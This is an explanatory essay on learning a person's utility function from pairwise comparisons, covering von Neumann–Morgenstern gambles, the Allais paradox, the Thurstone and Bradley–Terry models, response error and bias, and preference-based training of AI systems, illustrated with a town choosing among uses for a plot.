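To find the park's utility, the town sets the clinic at 1 and the car park at 0, since they are the resident's best and worst uses. It then offers a choice between a certain park and a gamble that gives the clinic with probability p and the car park otherwise. At p = 0.5 the resident takes the park, and at p = 0.75 the gamble. The town tries a value halfway between them, and each answer halves the remaining range. After seven answers the range is less than one percentage point wide. Suppose it closes in on 0.7. The park's utility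 must equal the gamble's expected utility:

u(park) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

The resident still only says which of two things is better. The numbers come from the probabilities in the questions, so the resident never has to give the park a score.

Suppose the same method puts housing at 0.4. The town can now evaluate gambles it never asked about, such as an even chance of the park or housing. Independence lets it replace the park with its equivalent, a 70% chance of the clinic, and housing with a 40% chance of the clinic. The overall chance of the clinic is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, with the car park otherwise. Any gamble over the four uses reduces to a single chance of the clinic rather than the car park, and the resident prefers whichever gamble gives the higher chance. That chance is the gamble's expected utility. This substitution is the main idea of the proof, which is why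 independence matters so much.

The town can now decide about the grant application too. An even chance of the clinic is worth 0.5 and a guaranteed park is worth 0.7, so the town should build the park.

### What the numbers leave open

The zero point and the unit are still arbitrary. The town chose 0 for the car park and 1 for the clinic, but it could have chosen 1 and 5. The park would then have a utility of 3.8, and housing 2.6. If u is one utility function that fits, the others all have the form a·u + b, where a is positive. Temperature works similarly, since multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives Fahrenheit.

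Such changes preserve the relative sizes of differences. On either scale, the step from the car park to the park is 7/3 times the step from the park to the clinic. But the ratio of two utilities has no meaning, because it depends on the scale. The park's utility is 1.75 times that of housing on the first scale and about 1.46 times on the second, so we cannot conclude that the park is 1.75 times as good.

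The town also cannot add one resident's utilities to another's. Two residents could give identical answers to every question about gambles and still care about the outcomes to different degrees. Both might be indifferent between the park and a 70% chance of the clinic, even though one would be delighted with the clinic and the other considers it merely the best of four poor options.

It is also somewhat unclear what the gaps measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes two people who would both rather have one cup of coffee than an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first but dislikes giving up a guaranteed cup. The gamble method assigns both people a utility function in which the second cup adds less than the first, which seems right only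 for the person who can't drink it. The resident's 0.7 may likewise mean that the park is nearly as good as the clinic, or that the resident dislikes taking risks with the plot.

Some theorists accept this, because they regard a utility function as merely a convenient way to represent preferences. It is more troubling for anyone who wants the numbers to represent how good outcomes are. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that treating dislike of risk as a fact about the value of money also has strange consequences. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth. If they maximise expected utility, they must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Many people might turn down the small bet, but hardly any would turn down every version of the large one.

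The town could instead ask the resident to compare changes, such as whether replacing the car park with the park would be a greater improvement than replacing the park with the clinic. The mathematician Franz Alt showed in 1936 how to construct utility from such comparisons, without gambles. This method keeps value separate from attitudes to risk, but the question is less familiar, and a town choosing between risky plans would still need to know how much risk the resident is willing to take.

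### The Allais paradox

The best-known objection to the independence axiom comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. It involves two separate choices, which are easiest to follow if you picture a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
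| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Most people choose A, the certain $1 million, over B. Most people also choose D over C, because a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Conversable Economist's *The Allais Paradox Revisited* (2022) uses the same probabilities with sums of 100 million and 500 million.

No utility function fits both choices. Let u(0), u(1) and u(5) be the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing A over B requires

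u(1) > 0.89 u(1) + 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Choosing D over C requires

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

These two inequalities contradict each other. In the table, A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11, and so do C and D. On those tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. By independence, the prize on tickets 12 to 100 should therefore not affect the choice, but it does.

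Allais devised the problem for a conference in Paris in 1952. *Allais's Paradox* (Mongin, 2014) says he intended it to shake the confidence that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms had given to supporters of expected utility. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) emphasises that he was making an argument about how a rational person should choose, though the problem is now often treated as evidence that people are irrational. If the common choices are mistakes, a value learning system should discount them. If they are reasonable, a perfect oracle could make them too, and the gamble method would then give the wrong utilities.

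Defenders of independence argue that the choices are mistakes. Suppose the person choosing learns only whether the ticket's number is above 11. If it is, the choice doesn't matter, because A and B pay the same, as do C and D. If it isn't, both problems offer the same choice between a certain $1 million and ten chances in eleven of winning $5 million. Someone who planned to take the million in one problem and the risk in the other must now abandon one plan or choose differently in identical situations. Opponents of independence reply either that a person can avoid this inconsistency or that it isn't irrational.

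A different reply keeps expected utility but describes the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing brings much more regret after turning down a certain million than when the chances were always poor. If "nothing" under B is therefore a worse outcome than "nothing" under D, the common choices no longer violate independence. This is plausible, and the proposal already requires full descriptions of outcomes. However, the same move could excuse any violation of the axioms, so somebody has to decide which differences count. Fuller descriptions also produce some impossible gambles, because the theorem covers every combination of outcomes and probabilities, including one that gives "nothing, with regret at having turned down a certain million" to a person who never had the chance of a certain million.

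Other philosophers and economists change the theory instead. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, a gamble's value starts from its worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person gives less weight to improvements that are unlikely. With that weighting and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the four gambles have these values:

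- A: 1
- B: 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D: 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

A beats B and D beats C, as most people choose.

Buchak's theory would also change the resident's utilities. If the resident weights probabilities by r(p) = p², indifference between the park and a 70% chance of the clinic means the park's utility is 0.7², or 0.49. The resident gives the same answer as before, but the designer interprets it under a different assumption. The same problem arises on a larger scale when inferring goals from behaviour, where the same choices fit different pairs of planner and reward.

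Further questions can help distinguish the two theories here, though. Suppose the town offers the resident a choice between an even gamble on the clinic or the park, and an 80% chance of the clinic with the car park otherwise. The even gamble is better under ordinary expected utility, at 0.85 against 0.80, but worse under the squared weighting, at about 0.62 against 0.64. The resident's answer would count against one of the two theories, but it wouldn't show whether an AI system should adopt the resident's attitude to risk when it plans on their behalf.

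The objection does not affect the first theorem. Someone who makes the Allais choices can still rank the clinic, park, housing and car park consistently, and a utility function still represents that ranking. The objection casts doubt only on the size of the gaps between the outcomes' utilities.

Independence may also fail when people evaluate AI systems. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider a company that prefers one chatbot to another and then learns that both will occasionally produce the same offensive text. If that makes both chatbots unusable, the company may become indifferent between them, although independence requires it to keep its preference. Describing the outcome as "the company withdraws the chatbot" might remove the conflict, but then the outcomes would no longer be individual texts.

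### The number of questions

Together, the two theorems suggest a three-step recipe for finding a person's utility function:

1. List every basic outcome.
2. Sort the outcomes from worst to best by pairwise comparison, and give the worst a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1.
3. For each outcome in between, find the gamble between the best and the worst that the person considers equally good.

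Sorting 1,000 outcomes takes thousands of questions, though far fewer than the 499,500 needed to compare every pair. There are 1000! possible orders (1,000 × 999 × 998 and so on down to 1), and k answers with two possibilities each can distinguish at most 2^k of them. The town therefore needs at least log₂(1000!) answers, or about 8,530, to be sure of finding the right order. Merge sort, the procedure that sorted the four uses, never needs more than 8,977. At ten seconds each, 8,530 answers would take almost 24 hours.

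A common shortcut estimates the number of questions needed to rank N outcomes as N log N. The logarithm must be base 2, which gives about 9,966 questions for 1,000 outcomes. A base-10 logarithm gives 3,000, or about a day's work, which is much too low because 3,000 answers can distinguish only about 10^903 orders, while 1,000 outcomes have about 10^2567. Ranking 100,000 outcomes takes at least about 1.5 million answers, or roughly two years of full-time work at the same speed.

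The third step, the gambles, adds 6,986 questions, at seven for each of the 998 outcomes between the best and the worst. The town could save time by skipping most of the second step, because the gambles also rank the outcomes. It would still need 1,498 comparisons to find the best and worst of the 1,000 outcomes, for a total of 8,484 questions. But outcomes whose utilities differ by less than about one percentage point would remain unranked, and with 1,000 outcomes between 0 and 1 there would be many of those.

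These totals also assume that every answer is right. Suppose that in the five-question sort the resident mistakenly says housing is better than the clinic. The town then merges "housing, clinic" with "park, car park". The resident correctly says that the park is better than housing, housing is better than the car park, and the clinic is better than the car park. The final order is park, housing, clinic, car park. The clinic has fallen from first to third, and ranks below the park although the town never asked the resident to compare the two.

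If the town had asked about all six pairs, the same slip would have given the clinic, park and housing two wins each. The answers would have contained a cycle, with the clinic above the park, the park above housing and housing above the clinic. The town would then have known that at least one answer was wrong, but not which one.

Mistakes can do more damage in a longer list. Suppose the town has sorted 999 outcomes and wants to add one that is better than all of them. An efficient procedure first compares it with the outcome in the middle. If the person answers that question wrong, the new outcome goes into the lower half and no later question can move it out, so the best outcome ends up in 501st place or lower. Even someone who answered 99.9% of questions correctly would make eight or nine mistakes in 8,530 answers. Sorting saves questions by removing the repetition that would reveal these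 mistakes, so methods that allow for random error need to ask some repeated questions.

The first step of the recipe causes the most trouble. Twenty yes-or-no features, such as whether the plot has trees or whether a bus stops there, give 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and sorting them would take at least 19 million answers. A whole future has far more than twenty features. People also can't list outcomes they have never thought of, and one of those may be better than anything on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unawareness and describes it as a challenge for every existing theory of how people should choose. Someone who suspects their list is incomplete can estimate how good or bad the missing outcomes might be, but still can't list them.

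The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies averaging utilities across the possible results of a gamble, but not adding the utilities of things that occur together. If the alternative is worth 0, an even chance of a clinic is worth half as much as a certain clinic, though half a clinic may be worth nothing. The town also can't assume that it can measure the utility of each feature separately and add up the results, because one feature can change the value of another. A bus stop, for example, may be worth much more beside a clinic than beside an empty plot.

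The practical alternative is to ask about a few pairs and estimate the rest, which requires an assumption about how outcomes are similar. Benavoli and Azzimonti use the example of home temperature. Sixteen temperatures, from 10 to 25 degrees, make 120 pairs, but their imaginary occupant, Alice, compares only 19. Her utility function has three peaks because she likes different temperatures for exercising, working and relaxing. Their method treats utility as an unknown function of temperature and starts with an assumption about how smoothly it varies, so an answer about 20 degrees is also evidence about 21. Similar temperatures are fairly easy to identify because temperatures have an obvious order. For a clinic, a park and a car park, the designer has to choose which features make two outcomes similar, and the resident's answers about one outcome will affect the estimated value of every outcome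 the designer considers similar to it.

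## Learning from answers that contain random error

Sorting works only if every answer is correct, but people make mistakes. A weaker assumption is that the resident may misread a question or briefly favor trees, but is more likely to choose the better outcome than the worse one each time the town asks. A single answer is then weak evidence, but many answers to the same question show which outcome the resident ranks higher.

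The proportions may also show how far apart the outcomes are. If the resident chooses the clinic over the car park 99 times in 100, but over the park only 73 times in 100, it is natural to conclude that the clinic is much better than the car park and somewhat better than the park. Two models, published in 1927 and 1952, estimate the size of these differences from the proportions.

### Thurstone's model

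People who compare the same two things on different occasions don't always give the same answer. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), built a model on this fact. Each time someone looks at a sample of handwriting, say, its apparent quality lands a little above or below its usual level, and they choose whichever sample looks better at that moment. If apparent quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of choosing sample 1 over sample 2 is

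P(1 over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂))

Here S₁ and S₂ are the usual levels, σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much each one fluctuates, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The correlation r is positive when a generous mood makes both samples look better, and negative when a good sample makes the other look worse.

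The equation has too many unknowns to solve. With n items there are n(n − 1)/2 proportions, one for each pair. If every pair had its own correlation, there would be as many correlations as proportions, leaving no data to determine the levels and fluctuations. Thurstone therefore described five cases, which become simpler as the assumptions become stronger. The simplest, Case V, gives every item the same fluctuation and sets the correlation to zero, so only the usual levels remain to be estimated.

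The model doesn't imply that the usual judgement is correct. Thurstone points out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that nobody has an objective test of correctness for qualities such as excellence, so the figures are "merely proportions of similar judgments". A value learning system needs the extra assumption that the resident's usual judgement is right. This is a normative assumption, as is the assumption of a perfect oracle.

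### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his own interest in the subject to experiments on taste and smell, where people judge more easily if they have only a few samples to consider at a time. He credits Zermelo with proposing the same model for chess in 1929. Each item has a positive worth w, and

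P(A over B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

If the utility u is the natural logarithm of w, this becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(u(B) − u(A)))

The probability depends only on the gap between the two utilities. It is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3.

Suppose the resident chooses the clinic over the park 73% of the time, and the park over housing 73% of the time. Each gap is about 1, so the gap between the clinic and housing is about 2, and the model predicts that the resident will choose the clinic over housing 88% of the time. The same calculation works with odds, which are the chance that an option is chosen divided by the chance that it isn't. A 73% chance is odds of about 2.7 to 1. Multiplying the odds for the two comparisons gives about 7.3 to 1, which is again a chance of 88%.

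This rule can fail. Suppose the town asks the resident to choose between the clinic and housing 100 times, and the clinic wins only 60. At a true rate of 88%, the number of wins would usually fall within about seven of 88, so chance can't plausibly explain the result. No set of utilities gives 73%, 73% and 60%. The resident may still have a consistent ordering, since the clinic usually beats both rivals and the park usually beats housing. But one number per outcome can't determine how decisively the resident chooses. Perhaps the clinic and the park are easy to compare because both are about health, while the clinic and housing are hard to compare because they serve different needs.

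Thurstone's Case V predicts 89% instead of 88%. Even if the town knew both 73% rates exactly, it would need about 4,000 further answers to tell the two predictions apart. Bradley reports that the models give very similar results in practice, citing a 1958 comparison that used tests of typewriter carbon paper. One argument for the later model, Bradley–Terry, is its simplicity. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) proposes a measure of simplicity for models of paired comparison and shows that, under plausible constraints, Bradley–Terry scores highest. That is a good reason to try it first, but the town still has to check it against the resident's answers to find out whether it describes the resident.

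### Fitting utilities to a set of answers

The likelihood of a set of answers is the probability that the model assigns to those answers. If the answers are independent, it is the product of their individual probabilities. Suppose the resident chooses the clinic over the park in 73 of 100 answers. If the model predicts a rate of p, the likelihood is p^73 × (1 − p)^27. The likelihood is highest at p = 0.73, which corresponds to a gap of ln(73/27), or about 0.99. At that gap, the answers are about 59,000 times as probable as they would be if the resident chose by tossing a coin.

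With many outcomes, a computer has to fit all the utilities together. It usually does so by minimising the negative logarithm of the likelihood:

loss = sum over all answers of ln(1 + e^(u(loser) − u(winner)))

A common method, gradient descent, starts from arbitrary utilities and repeatedly changes them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a single answer, the computer adds η(1 − p) to the winner's utility and subtracts the same amount from the loser's, where p is the probability the model assigned to the resident's answer and η is a small step size.

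Suppose η is 0.1 and every utility starts at 0. The predicted chance that the clinic beats the park is then 50%, so a win raises the clinic's utility to 0.05 and lowers the park's to −0.05. Once the predicted chance has reached 73%, another win moves each utility by only 0.027, while a loss moves each back by 0.073. If the clinic actually wins 73% of the time, these moves balance on average, because 0.73 × 0.027 = 0.27 × 0.073, and the utilities stop drifting. The Elo system for rating chess players works in much the same way.

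### Where the sizes of the gaps come from

The town needed gambles to find out how far apart the four uses were. A Bradley–Terry fit produces gaps without gambles, deriving them entirely from the resident's errors.

Suppose the resident chooses the clinic over the park 100 times out of 100. The probability of those answers is 51% with a gap of 5 and 99.5% with a gap of 10, and it keeps rising as the gap widens. No gap fits best, so the fitted gap grows for as long as the computer keeps running. This happens whether the clinic is slightly better than the park or vastly better, so error-free answers about outcomes that are certain reveal only a ranking.

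Bradley describes a partial version of this problem. If two of four samples in a taste test win every comparison with the other two, the estimated worth of the losing samples falls to zero. The answers still determine the odds between the two winners and between the two losers, but they set no upper limit on the gap between winners and losers. Designers can stop such a gap from growing by adding a penalty for large utilities to the loss function. Its final size then depends on the penalty and the number of questions, neither of which is related to how good the clinic is.

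When people do waver, the size of their random errors is the unit for measuring the gap in value between two outcomes. If the resident is tired and their errors double in size, the clinic's share of the answers falls from 73% to 62% and the fitted gap between clinic and park halves from 1 to 0.5, even though the clinic is no less valuable than before.

Differences in ambiguity, meaning how hard each outcome is to judge, also distort the scale. Thurstone (1927), in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, imagines three increasingly ambiguous samples of handwriting, A, B and C. B's apparent quality fluctuates one and a half times as much as A's, and C's one and a half times as much as B's. Judges prefer B to A 71% of the time, and C to B just as often, yet the gap in quality between B and C is one and a half times the gap between A and B. Thurstone thinks it safe to assume equal ambiguity for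 metal weights that all look alike, but not for pieces of English composition. Whole futures probably differ in ambiguity even more than compositions do.

### Random error and bias

An oracle that is right on average can make errors in either direction, as long as they don't favour one side strongly enough to change its usual answer. Suppose the clinic's utility is 1 higher than the park's, so that with random error alone a resident would choose the clinic 73% of the time. But the town's leaflet has a photograph of a sunny park and none of a clinic, which adds 1.5 to the park's apparent utility in every comparison. The apparent gap is now 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the clinic's share of the answers falls to 38%. The table gives the chance that a majority of the answers will favour the clinic.

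| Number of answers | Random error only | Random error and the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 11 | 95% | 20% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | Under 1% |

More answers average out the random error but not the bias, so the town becomes more confident in a biased estimate. After 10,000 answers, it would estimate the gap at −0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.04, and the answers would fit the model perfectly. Asking again without the photograph would reveal the bias, but someone would first have to suspect that the photograph was affecting the answers. Ignorance can have the same effect, because a resident who doesn't know an important fact about the clinic will be misled in every answer.

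The same distinction matters when developers train chatbots. The people or programs that judge a chatbot's replies may favour long ones, or their standards may drift. Their answers then differ systematically from those of an ideal judge, and Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) argue in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* that independent random error is the wrong model for this. Training can amplify these systematic errors when the chatbot's own replies supply the next round of comparisons.

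Their remedy is to assume that the probability of each answer differs from the ideal judge's by no more than some limit, and to train for the worst case within that limit. They prove that, for one standard class of chatbot models, this amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty that grows as training changes the chatbot's odds of giving one reply rather than another. The penalty makes training more cautious, but it can't show which way the judges lean. The photograph lowers the clinic's share by 35 percentage points, so a town that allowed for an error of 10 points would still get the wrong answer, and it couldn't tell from the resident's answers that the limit was too low.

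### Predicting answers to questions nobody asked

A fitted model also predicts the results for pairs that nobody compared. Bradley works through a taste test of four variations of one product, with 372 comparisons. Nobody compared the third variation with the fourth, but people compared both with the other two. The third won 72% of its comparisons with the first and 27% of those with the second, while the fourth won 60% and 19%. The fitted worths are, in order, 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143, so the predicted chance that the third would beat the fourth is 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.143), or 62%. A statistical test gave no reason to doubt the model for these data.

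This works only if the comparisons connect all the items. If people had compared only the first variation with the second, and the third with the fourth, it would be impossible to tell from the answers how the first two variations compare with the other two.

A value learning system must also evaluate outcomes that appear in no comparison. Designers handle this by calculating utility from a description of the outcome, often with a neural network, a program that contains many adjustable numbers. The gradient steps change those numbers rather than each utility separately. The network can then use a new outcome's resemblance to familiar ones, while a chess rating system has to give a new player some standard starting score. Sun, Shen and Ton prove how quickly Bradley–Terry estimates from deep networks improve as answers accumulate. This rate matters because developers compare each text with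 only a few others.

Even a small network can recover the order of a short list when a tenth of the answers are random. It will also return utilities when the answers form a cycle. If a person usually chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, at the same rate for each pair, the best fit gives all three the same utility. Someone who saw only the fitted utilities couldn't distinguish that person from one who was indifferent among A, B and C.

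Predicting people's answers correctly doesn't guarantee that the system has found the right utility function. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* examines utility functions that are weighted sums of known features. For instance, a plan's utility might be *a* times the size of its garden plus *b* times the number of buses that stop there. If the answers contain no errors and a fixed process supplies the questions, the system can learn to predict further answers efficiently, and the number of answers it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

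The weights a and b may still be impossible to recover. Suppose that in every question, one plan has both the larger garden and more buses. The resident always chooses that plan, whatever the weights are. The system can predict every such answer without learning how many buses are worth giving up for a larger garden, which the town needs to know when it can't afford both.

If the system can choose the questions, it can recover the weights efficiently, even from answers that contain random error. It could ask the resident to choose between a large garden with no buses and a small garden with two buses, then use the answer to decide what to ask next. When the system can't choose the questions, random error makes even prediction harder in the worst case. The resident answers almost at random when two plans are nearly equal, so each answer gives very little information if all the questions supplied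 are near-ties.

But random error can also help. The paper cites earlier work by Zhu and colleagues showing that a system can estimate the weights from answers to questions it is given, if the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the questions are varied enough. If someone errs more often when two plans are closer in value, the system can infer the size of the gap from how often they err, even when one plan is better in every respect.

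### Learning goals for robots and video games

Researchers had already trained systems from human comparisons before 2017, but mostly on small problems with features that programmers chose by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the method to deep learning, which uses large neural networks. They combined it with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error how to collect reward. Three processes ran side by side:

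1. A system controlled a simulated robot or played a video game, and learned to increase its predicted reward.
2. People watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip.
3. A separate network learned to predict reward from those choices.

The third process used the Bradley–Terry model, with a clip's utility equal to the sum of its predicted rewards. People could also call two clips equal, which counted as half a choice for each, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. People sometimes press the wrong button even when one clip is far better than the other, a case where the basic model predicts almost no errors. The researchers therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which limits the predicted probability of any choice to 95%.

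The researchers knew the true reward for each standard task, so they could compare people's answers with those of a program that always chose the clip with the higher reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, systems that learned from 700 comparisons nearly matched systems that received the true reward directly. Depending on the task, people's answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. On one task people's answers were better, apparently because the researchers had asked people to prefer a robot that stood upright.

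Results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each, were more mixed. A set of human answers was often about as useful as a set from the program that was 40% smaller. In Q*bert, the system that learned from people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a similar system trained on the true reward, because people gave it credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

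The method also worked for goals that nobody had written as a formula. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do a series of backflips. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, against about $25 for the computing in an Atari experiment. These results are good evidence that a system can cope with ordinary slips in people's answers, but weaker evidence that it can cope with bias or ignorance, because people could see most of what mattered in a two-second clip.

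When the researchers collected every comparison at the start of training, the predicted reward captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long, repetitive volleys. As a system learns, it reaches situations unlike those in the early clips, and the early answers are a poor guide to them. The researchers largely prevented this problem by continuing to ask people about the system's current behaviour.

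### What the fit recovers when the model is false

If the resident's rates are 73%, 73% and 60%, no utilities reproduce them, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model will still return some. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predictions are closest to the true proportions. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another, and weight each pair by how often people compared it.

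If the town asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted rates are 61% for the clinic over the park, 61% for the park over housing, and 72% for the clinic over housing. Each is wrong by about 12 percentage points. If the town asks about the clinic and housing ten times as often as about the other pairs, the fitted rates become 56%, 56% and 62%. The estimated gap between the clinic and housing falls from 0.93 to 0.48, although the resident hasn't changed.

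The fit can even put outcomes in the wrong order. Suppose people choose the clinic over the park 55% of the time, the clinic over housing 60% of the time, and the park over housing 90% of the time. People usually choose the clinic over either alternative. But when every pair comes up equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks outcomes by how often people chose them in total. In 100 questions about each pair, people choose the clinic 115 times and the park 135 times, so the fit puts the park first.

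Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model is guaranteed to hold if developers draw every winning text from one source and, independently, every losing text from another. A text's utility is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the winning source to its probability in the losing source. This is useful for anyone who produces training data with one good text generator and one bad one. But the utilities describe the difference between the two generators, and people need not have compared any of the pairs.

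### When two options are alike

The Bradley–Terry model has no counterpart to Thurstone's correlation r, which matters most when two options are similar. Suppose the town is considering two similar clinic designs and a park, and the resident values all three equally on average. On days when the resident is thinking about health, both clinic designs look good, and on other days both look bad. The resident's answers for each pair split 50–50, just as they would if the three values fluctuated independently, so pairwise answers can't show whether the values are correlated.

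Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove a general version of this. With three or more options whose utilities follow a joint normal distribution, infinitely many different distributions give the same proportions for every pair. Pairwise answers can't distinguish between them, however many are collected, but choices of the best of three options can. In the town's case, if the values are independent, residents choose each option a third of the time. If the values of the two clinic designs rise and fall together, residents choose the park about half the time and each design about a quarter. Knowing the correlation improves prediction, because a resident who has just chosen one clinic design over the park will probably choose the other design over it too.

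If the oracle were perfect, asking which of three options is best would add nothing to pairwise comparisons, since the best option wins both of its comparisons. Pairwise comparisons lose information only when the answers contain random error.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the odds rule on similar options using 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots from the website Chatbot Arena. Visitors to the site compare replies from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one, and the site ranks the chatbots with a Bradley–Terry fit. Bakshi and colleagues couldn't tell from the votes alone which pairs had correlated utilities, so they first classified the pairs using public information about each chatbot's developer and model family. They then estimated how much the gap in direct votes exceeded the gap implied by the chatbots' scores for related pairs,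 relative to unrelated pairs.

| Relation between the two models | Multiplier on the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one developer | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. For example, the language model Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the 7,797 votes that were not ties, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Thurstone's formula suggests that this happens because near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses. These cancel out in a direct comparison, so the vote depends on the few details in which the models differ. If unrelated models have uncorrelated utilities, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47. Bradley had noticed something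 related in food research, where a bad fit often meant that one or more samples had a characteristic the others lacked.

A smaller set of 135,634 votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, in the same order as the table. The figure for versions of one model is the least certain, since it falls from 1.37 to 1.21 in an analysis that keeps the ties. Correcting for similarity barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so the flaw mainly affects the sizes of the gaps between scores. Some of the effect could come from differences in taste among the many voters. The votes also do not prove that the programs used to train chatbots have the same flaw, because those programs score each reply to a particular question, while Chatbot Arena gives each chatbot one score across all questions.

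A town could make a similar mistake when comparing two nearly identical clinic designs. If the resident consistently preferred the one with the better entrance, the fit might assign a large value to a trivial advantage.

### Gambles with response errors

People are inconsistent about gambles too. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that consistency in risky choices averages about 75–85%. Suppose the resident gives the same answer to a repeated question 80% of the time, and errors are equally likely in every question. The resident then chooses the option they usually prefer about 89% of the time, and has only a 43% chance of doing so seven times in a row. Halving the range seven times would therefore usually include at least one error.

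Chen and Liu add random error to the theory of expected utility. The probability of choosing gamble X over gamble Y is

P(X over Y) = 1 / (1 + e^((EU(Y) − EU(X)) / s))

where EU is expected utility and s is the size of the error. Their method looks for the utility function and the value of s that together make the answers most probable. It applies to sums of money, and it assumes that more money is better, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and that utility never rises too steeply. With these constraints a computer can solve the problem efficiently. The paper proves that the estimates approach the true utilities as answers accumulate, provided the gambles meet certain conditions.

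The method sets the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, as the town did, so it no longer needs the resident's errors as a unit of measurement. The gaps come from the probabilities in the questions, and the errors only make them harder to estimate precisely. A resident who always gave the same answer to the same question could still show that the park is worth about 0.7, whereas a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their answers about outcomes that are certain would give gaps that grow without limit. The constraints on the shape of the utility function are harder to apply to the four uses, which have no natural order.

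Random error of this kind can't explain the Allais paradox, because gambles A and B differ in expected utility by exactly as much as C and D do. If the errors are the same size in both questions, a person should choose A over B exactly as often as C over D, and so should a group of people with different utility functions. Most people choose A over B and D over C, so either their errors are biased or they aren't maximising expected utility.

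## The argument for comparisons as the starting assumption

People's comparisons contain errors, leave out information and sometimes fit no utility function at all. A designer might therefore prefer to start from what people do, the scores they give or the principles they write down. The argument for starting from comparisons has four premises, which come from different writers:

1. A system that learns what people want needs some normative assumption.
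2. Sooner or later, people check every candidate assumption against their own judgements.
3. A comparison requires less of a person than other ways of expressing a judgement. It requires no unit of measurement, no skill at producing the outcome and no ethical theory.
4. Comparisons are enough to construct a utility function.

If all four are true, designers should start by assuming that people's comparisons are correct and change that assumption only when they have a reason. This is a claim about the burden of proof. It could hold even if people often compared badly, as long as the alternatives were worse.

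### Checking an assumption against people's judgements

The first premise follows from the impossibility result, because the resident's votes fit a reward function and its exact opposite equally well. *Normative assumptions* adds that a normative assumption helps define what a person wants, so no observation can show it is correct. Designers can only ask whether it gives a good definition "according to our judgment".

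This already comes close to the second premise. Suppose the town wants to filter out the resident's biased answers. Like labels for lies, labels for bias come from people, who in this case answer questions such as "Was that opinion biased?" If the neighbours supply the labels, their own biases help to decide which of the resident's opinions count. *Normative assumptions* extends the point to machine learning in general, where people provide the data and the labels, adjust the settings after seeing the results, and judge which method works better. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) argues for a more basic reason that information about these systems' objectives must ultimately come from people, which is that we want the systems to do what we want.

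All this shows only that human answers are hard to avoid, not that they are correct. *Normative assumptions* describes a hypothetical procedure that collects people's statements about values and about which of those statements to trust, then learns from both. As a definition of human values, this would be better than nothing, but it would probably fail badly in some unusual cases.

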